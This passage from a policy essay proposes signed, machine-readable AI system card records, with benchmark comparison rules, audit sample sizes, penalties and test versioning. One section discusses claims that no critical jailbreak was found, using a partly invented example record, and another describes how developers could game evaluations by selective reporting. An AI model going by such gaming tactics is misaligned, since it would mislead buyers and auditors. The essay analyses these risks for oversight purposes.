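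A model's highest effort setting does not always give its best score. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the engineer Aleksei Aleinikov (2026) reports that the model scored 49.1% at "xhigh" for $14.19 a task, but 45.7% at "max" for $44.70. A buyer who assumed "max" was best would pay about three times as much for a worse result.

The metric needs its own field because 49.1% is a weighted score, not the share of tasks that the model completed. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains that graders mark each solution against a weighted list of criteria and give zero to any solution that fails an essential one. The card also needs to identify the version of the test, because Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes two versions of the earlier test, one with 150 tasks and one with only the hardest 100.

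These details are often missing from announcements. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that companies publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling, which can make comparing two scores misleading. But such details can be recorded. The *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* page on LLM Reference, an independent tracking site, already lists the configuration, test version, harness, evaluator and date for its entries.

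The evidence file would hold the result of every attempt. Anthropic might not want to publish it, partly because it could reveal the tasks to other developers. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, so changing the file would change the hash. Anthropic can publish the hash now and later show the file to an auditor, who can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file since.

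### Comparing it with the test maker's result

Cognition's launch post has no result for Fable 5.2 because it appeared 13 days before the model. If Cognition later runs the model and publishes a record with the same schema, the bank's software would first check both records' signatures and expiry dates. It would then compare every field that could affect the score, including the model, test version, effort and harness. If any differ, the software should not compare the scores, because they measure different things.

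If they all match, it can compare the scores. Repeated runs of the same model on the same tasks vary a little, and in this example each company gives a 95% margin of 2 points. If the runs are independent, the margin for the difference between them is:

√(2.0² + 2.0²) = 2.8 points

| Cognition's result for Fable 5.2 | What the software concludes |
|---|---|
| 48.2% at xhigh | Confirmed: a difference of 0.9 is within the margin |
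| 45.7% at max | Not comparable, because the effort differs |
| 45.7% at xhigh | Mismatch: a difference of 3.4 is outside the margin |
| None yet | Unconfirmed |

A mismatch doesn't show which company is wrong, so the software shouldn't label Anthropic's record false. It should check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Both scores, 49.1% and 45.7%, exceed the bank's 45% requirement, so the software can go ahead with the purchase and note the dispute. If the bank required 48%, the software should hold the purchase and send both records to both companies. The cost field may explain the mismatch. If it shows that Cognition spent about $44 a task, Cognition probably ran the model at "max" and labelled the run wrongly.

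If neither company explains the difference within, say, 30 days, the bank could use the lower score. That would protect the bank but give Cognition some power over its competitors. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) uses FrontierCode 1.1 to promote the company's own coding model, which scored 50.0%, within a point of Fable 5.1. Cognition is also a customer of Anthropic, whose score it would be checking. It uses Claude models inside Devin, its AI software engineer, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026).

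There is some evidence that this hasn't distorted the test: Cognition's own product, SWE-2, fell to 23.9% on version 2.0, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%. Grading errors are still possible. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* acknowledges that grading against such criteria is subjective and describes several layers of review to control for this. A bank that relied heavily on the score would want a second outside result.

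A second result confirms the first only if it comes from a separate run. Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode 1.1 figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so a matching number on both sites is not independent confirmation. The "run_by" field lets software detect that both figures come from the same run and count them as one source.

### A safety claim with nothing to compare

In its September card, Anthropic reports that it hasn't found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning a way around the safeguards that would allow very serious misuse. This claim fits the same schema. In the record below, the hours, the dates and the decision to withhold the evidence are invented.

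```
model:              claude-fable-5-1
claim:              critical_jailbreak_found
value:              no
severity_scale:     Anthropic, 2026
tester_hours:       1000
search_ended:       2026-08-25
run_by:             Anthropic
expires:            2027-03-01
evidence:           withheld
counterpart:        none
signature:          Anthropic, key 2026-A, c07d...
```

The software can confirm that the record is valid, current and signed, but it finds no counterpart and has to mark the claim "unconfirmed".

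If a researcher found a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1 in October, Anthropic's statement that it hadn't found one by September could still be true. Only an internal report from before the card's publication could contradict it. An auditor would need access to Anthropic's files to find such a report, and would then have to agree that the jailbreak it described was "critical".

A gatekeeper, such as a bank, could do harm by accepting only systems with no reported critical jailbreak, because this would favour developers that searched less. Suppose a critical jailbreak exists and each 100 hours of searching has a 10% chance of finding it. A developer that searches for 100 hours will report none 90% of the time, while one that searches for 1,000 hours will report none only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

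The bank would do better to set a minimum number of testing hours. If an outside firm does some of the testing and publishes its own count, that part of the company's figure can be checked. But a thousand hours by people who don't know how to attack a model may be less useful than ten by someone who does. The bank's software has nothing else useful to compare, so somebody has to read the prose and decide whether to trust the company's testing.

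### How many records to audit

A counterpart record is useless if nobody looks at it, and many fields in a system card won't have one. The remaining rule is to pay an independent body to regularly check a random sample of records, and to attach a consequence to errors. Food labels are a warning, since US regulators stopped random sampling even after it had exposed widespread errors, as Shen and colleagues recount.

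Detecting a problem takes surprisingly few records. If 5% of all records are false, each one the auditor picks has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that a sample of *n* contains no false record is 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs this to be 5% or less:

0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1%, which is slightly too high

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%, so the auditor needs 59 records

For an error rate of 30%, the same calculation gives nine, because 0.7⁹ is 4.0%. But auditors also miss errors. In the Lalaine study of privacy labels, software caught only about three quarters of the apps that people had found to be non-compliant. The last column assumes an auditor does no better.

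| True error rate | Records needed if the auditor catches every error | Records needed if the auditor catches three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 79 |
| 30% | 9 | 12 |

These samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but they are too small to measure how common errors are. An auditor would need about 323 records to estimate an error rate of around 30% to within 5 points.

The calculation also assumes a large collection in which each record is equally likely to be picked. A developer with only 100 records, five of them false, would need to have 45 checked. Taking all 59 from a few companies would be a mistake, because a fault in one test system can cause errors in every record it produces. Six domains produced about 40% of the faulty compact policies in the P3P study.

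Checking a coding score is affordable. FrontierCode 1.1's main version has 100 tasks, and its metric is the mean of five attempts, according to LLM Reference. If FrontierCode 2.0 is similar and $14.19 pays for one attempt, repeating the test on Fable 5.2 would cost about $7,100. Fifty-nine such checks would cost about $420,000 before salaries. Tests that need biologists or experienced hackers would cost more.

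Companies could pay for audits through a common fund, but the auditor should choose which records to check. TRUSTe's paying customers had about as many faulty compact policies as other sites, and TRUSTe wasn't checking those policies.

Unless false records have consequences, the auditor would only be publishing statistics. If the auditor samples 59 of 1,500 records, each has about a 4% chance of selection. Even if every false record in the sample led to a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53, the expected fine for a false record would be only about $40,000. A developer might earn far more than that from an inflated score. If one material error led the auditor to check all of a developer's records, a developer with several false ones would have much more to lose.

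Rivals could also sue over deceptive system cards. Shen and colleagues point out that the Lanham Act, a US law, lets a company sue a competitor whose deceptive claims have harmed it. The juice maker POM Wonderful used it to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice. AI companies have the motive and the computing power to repeat each other's coding tests, but they are less able to challenge a claim about jailbreaks. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive.

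The best objection to penalties is that companies may publish less or write vaguely, much as food makers over-reported sesame. Fines should therefore apply only where a law or a gatekeeper already requires the record. Developers that correct their own mistakes before an audit should not be fined. Such a fine would have given Anthropic a reason not to announce its correction to the June card.

### Gaming, small developers and trade secrets

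The easiest way to game this design is to report results selectively. A developer can run FrontierCode five times, publish the best result and sign it truthfully. With a margin of error of 2 points, that would raise the published score by about 1.2 points on average, and a comparison that allows differences of up to 2.8 points would usually not detect it. The developer could also run ten different tests and publish only the three that went well.

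A gatekeeper can limit selective reporting by naming the tests it wants, so that a missing result is easy to notice. Test makers could also require developers to register each run before it starts, which would give the test makers a record of unpublished runs. But developers can practise on similar tasks before they register. They can also train a model for a test that buyers care about, so that the score is accurate but a poor guide to how the model performs on other work. Auditors would need fresh tasks to detect that.

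Even a short record would be expensive for small developers. A start-up that couldn't afford a $7,100 test run might lose customers to a larger company with a worse product. But many small companies build on someone else's model, and they could cite that model's record by number and report only their changes. Platforms could generate the remaining technical fields, as Hugging Face does with Croissant files for datasets.

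Lawmakers could make small developers answer every field but let them write "not_run" without a penalty. This would be a better compromise than exempting them entirely, which would leave gaps where information is already scarcest. Google's privacy labels, for example, were least common among the least popular apps. SB 53 already distinguishes developers by size, keeping its heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million.

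Trade secrets are less of a problem for test results than for training data. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest generating two versions of a card from the same information, one for internal use and one for the public. An auditor could use hashes to confirm that the public version matched the internal one. A developer that may have trained on copyrighted books also has to worry about lawsuits, and Shen and colleagues note that honest disclosure can increase that risk. It will probably write "withheld" in any field about copyright, even if the schema is improved.

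### Tests that change within months

Cognition used the FrontierCode 1.1 test to promote SWE-2 on 10 September 2026, then replaced the test on 27 October. The new version draws on 55% more code repositories and has 43% more essential criteria. All eight models that Cognition compared scored lower on it, by 9 to 27 points.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
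| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

If the bank's rule had been simply "at least 45% on FrontierCode", six of these models would have passed in September and one in November, although the models hadn't got any worse. The order also changed, with SWE-2 third on the old test and sixth on the new one.

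The AI Disclosures Project may therefore be right that it is too early to fix a reporting format for everything. A schema can still accommodate new tests if it defines the format of a test result and leaves the names of tests to a separate list. When Cognition releases version 3.0 of its test, somebody can add it to the list without changing any software. Gatekeepers then review their thresholds whenever a test changes. P3P lacked this flexibility in practice because Internet Explorer never adopted the improved compact policies in the P3P 1.1 draft.

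Someone has to maintain the list of tests, decide which ones to include and resist companies that want to add their own. New kinds of risk might also require fields that the schema lacks, so it should have its own version number and a set date for its next revision. Frequent revisions annoy engineers, so the part that every record shares should be as small as possible.

### What existing proposals include

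Two of the proposals already cover a good part of this design, though they were written for different purposes.

| Design rule | Hazard-Aware System Card (Sidhpurwala and colleagues) | Policy Card (Mavračić) |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a gatekeeper's decision | Describes release gates and purchasing tools, but names no gatekeeper | Yes: whether to allow, deny or escalate an agent's action |
| Reject invalid records | Yes, with a schema | Yes, with a schema and extra checks for consistency |
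| Prefer facts with a counterpart record | No | Compares an agent's conduct with its rules through the operator's logs |
| Generate and sign fields | Yes | Mentions cryptographic proof as a possible extension |
| Allow honest qualifications | Has a section for limitations and known biases | Allows exceptions with a reason, an approver and a time limit |
| Use versions and expiry dates | Versions; tools can flag old entries | Versions; has start and end dates |
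| Keep judgments in prose | Produces a page for readers, but doesn't mark judgments | Mostly rules, so few judgments arise |
| Audit samples and attach consequences | Keeps a history for auditors, but proposes no sampling or penalty | Critical failures trigger an audit or escalation |

Sidhpurwala and colleagues give the most detail on how a company could produce a card with little manual work. They say much less about how an outsider would discover that a card was wrong, although they want customers' software to rely on it.

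A system card could borrow useful details from Policy Cards, in which every exception to a rule has an approver and a time limit. This would also suit a developer that wants to withhold a result for a few months while it fixes a flaw. The published extract of the schema doesn't require the card itself to have an end date. A system card should require one, because a developer with an out-of-date but flattering score has no reason to add it voluntarily.

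Croissant comes closest to meeting the first two rules in practice, at least for datasets, because NeurIPS requires a Croissant file. The conference would be a good place to try an audit, since it could draw 59 of the new files at random each year and compare them with the datasets they describe.
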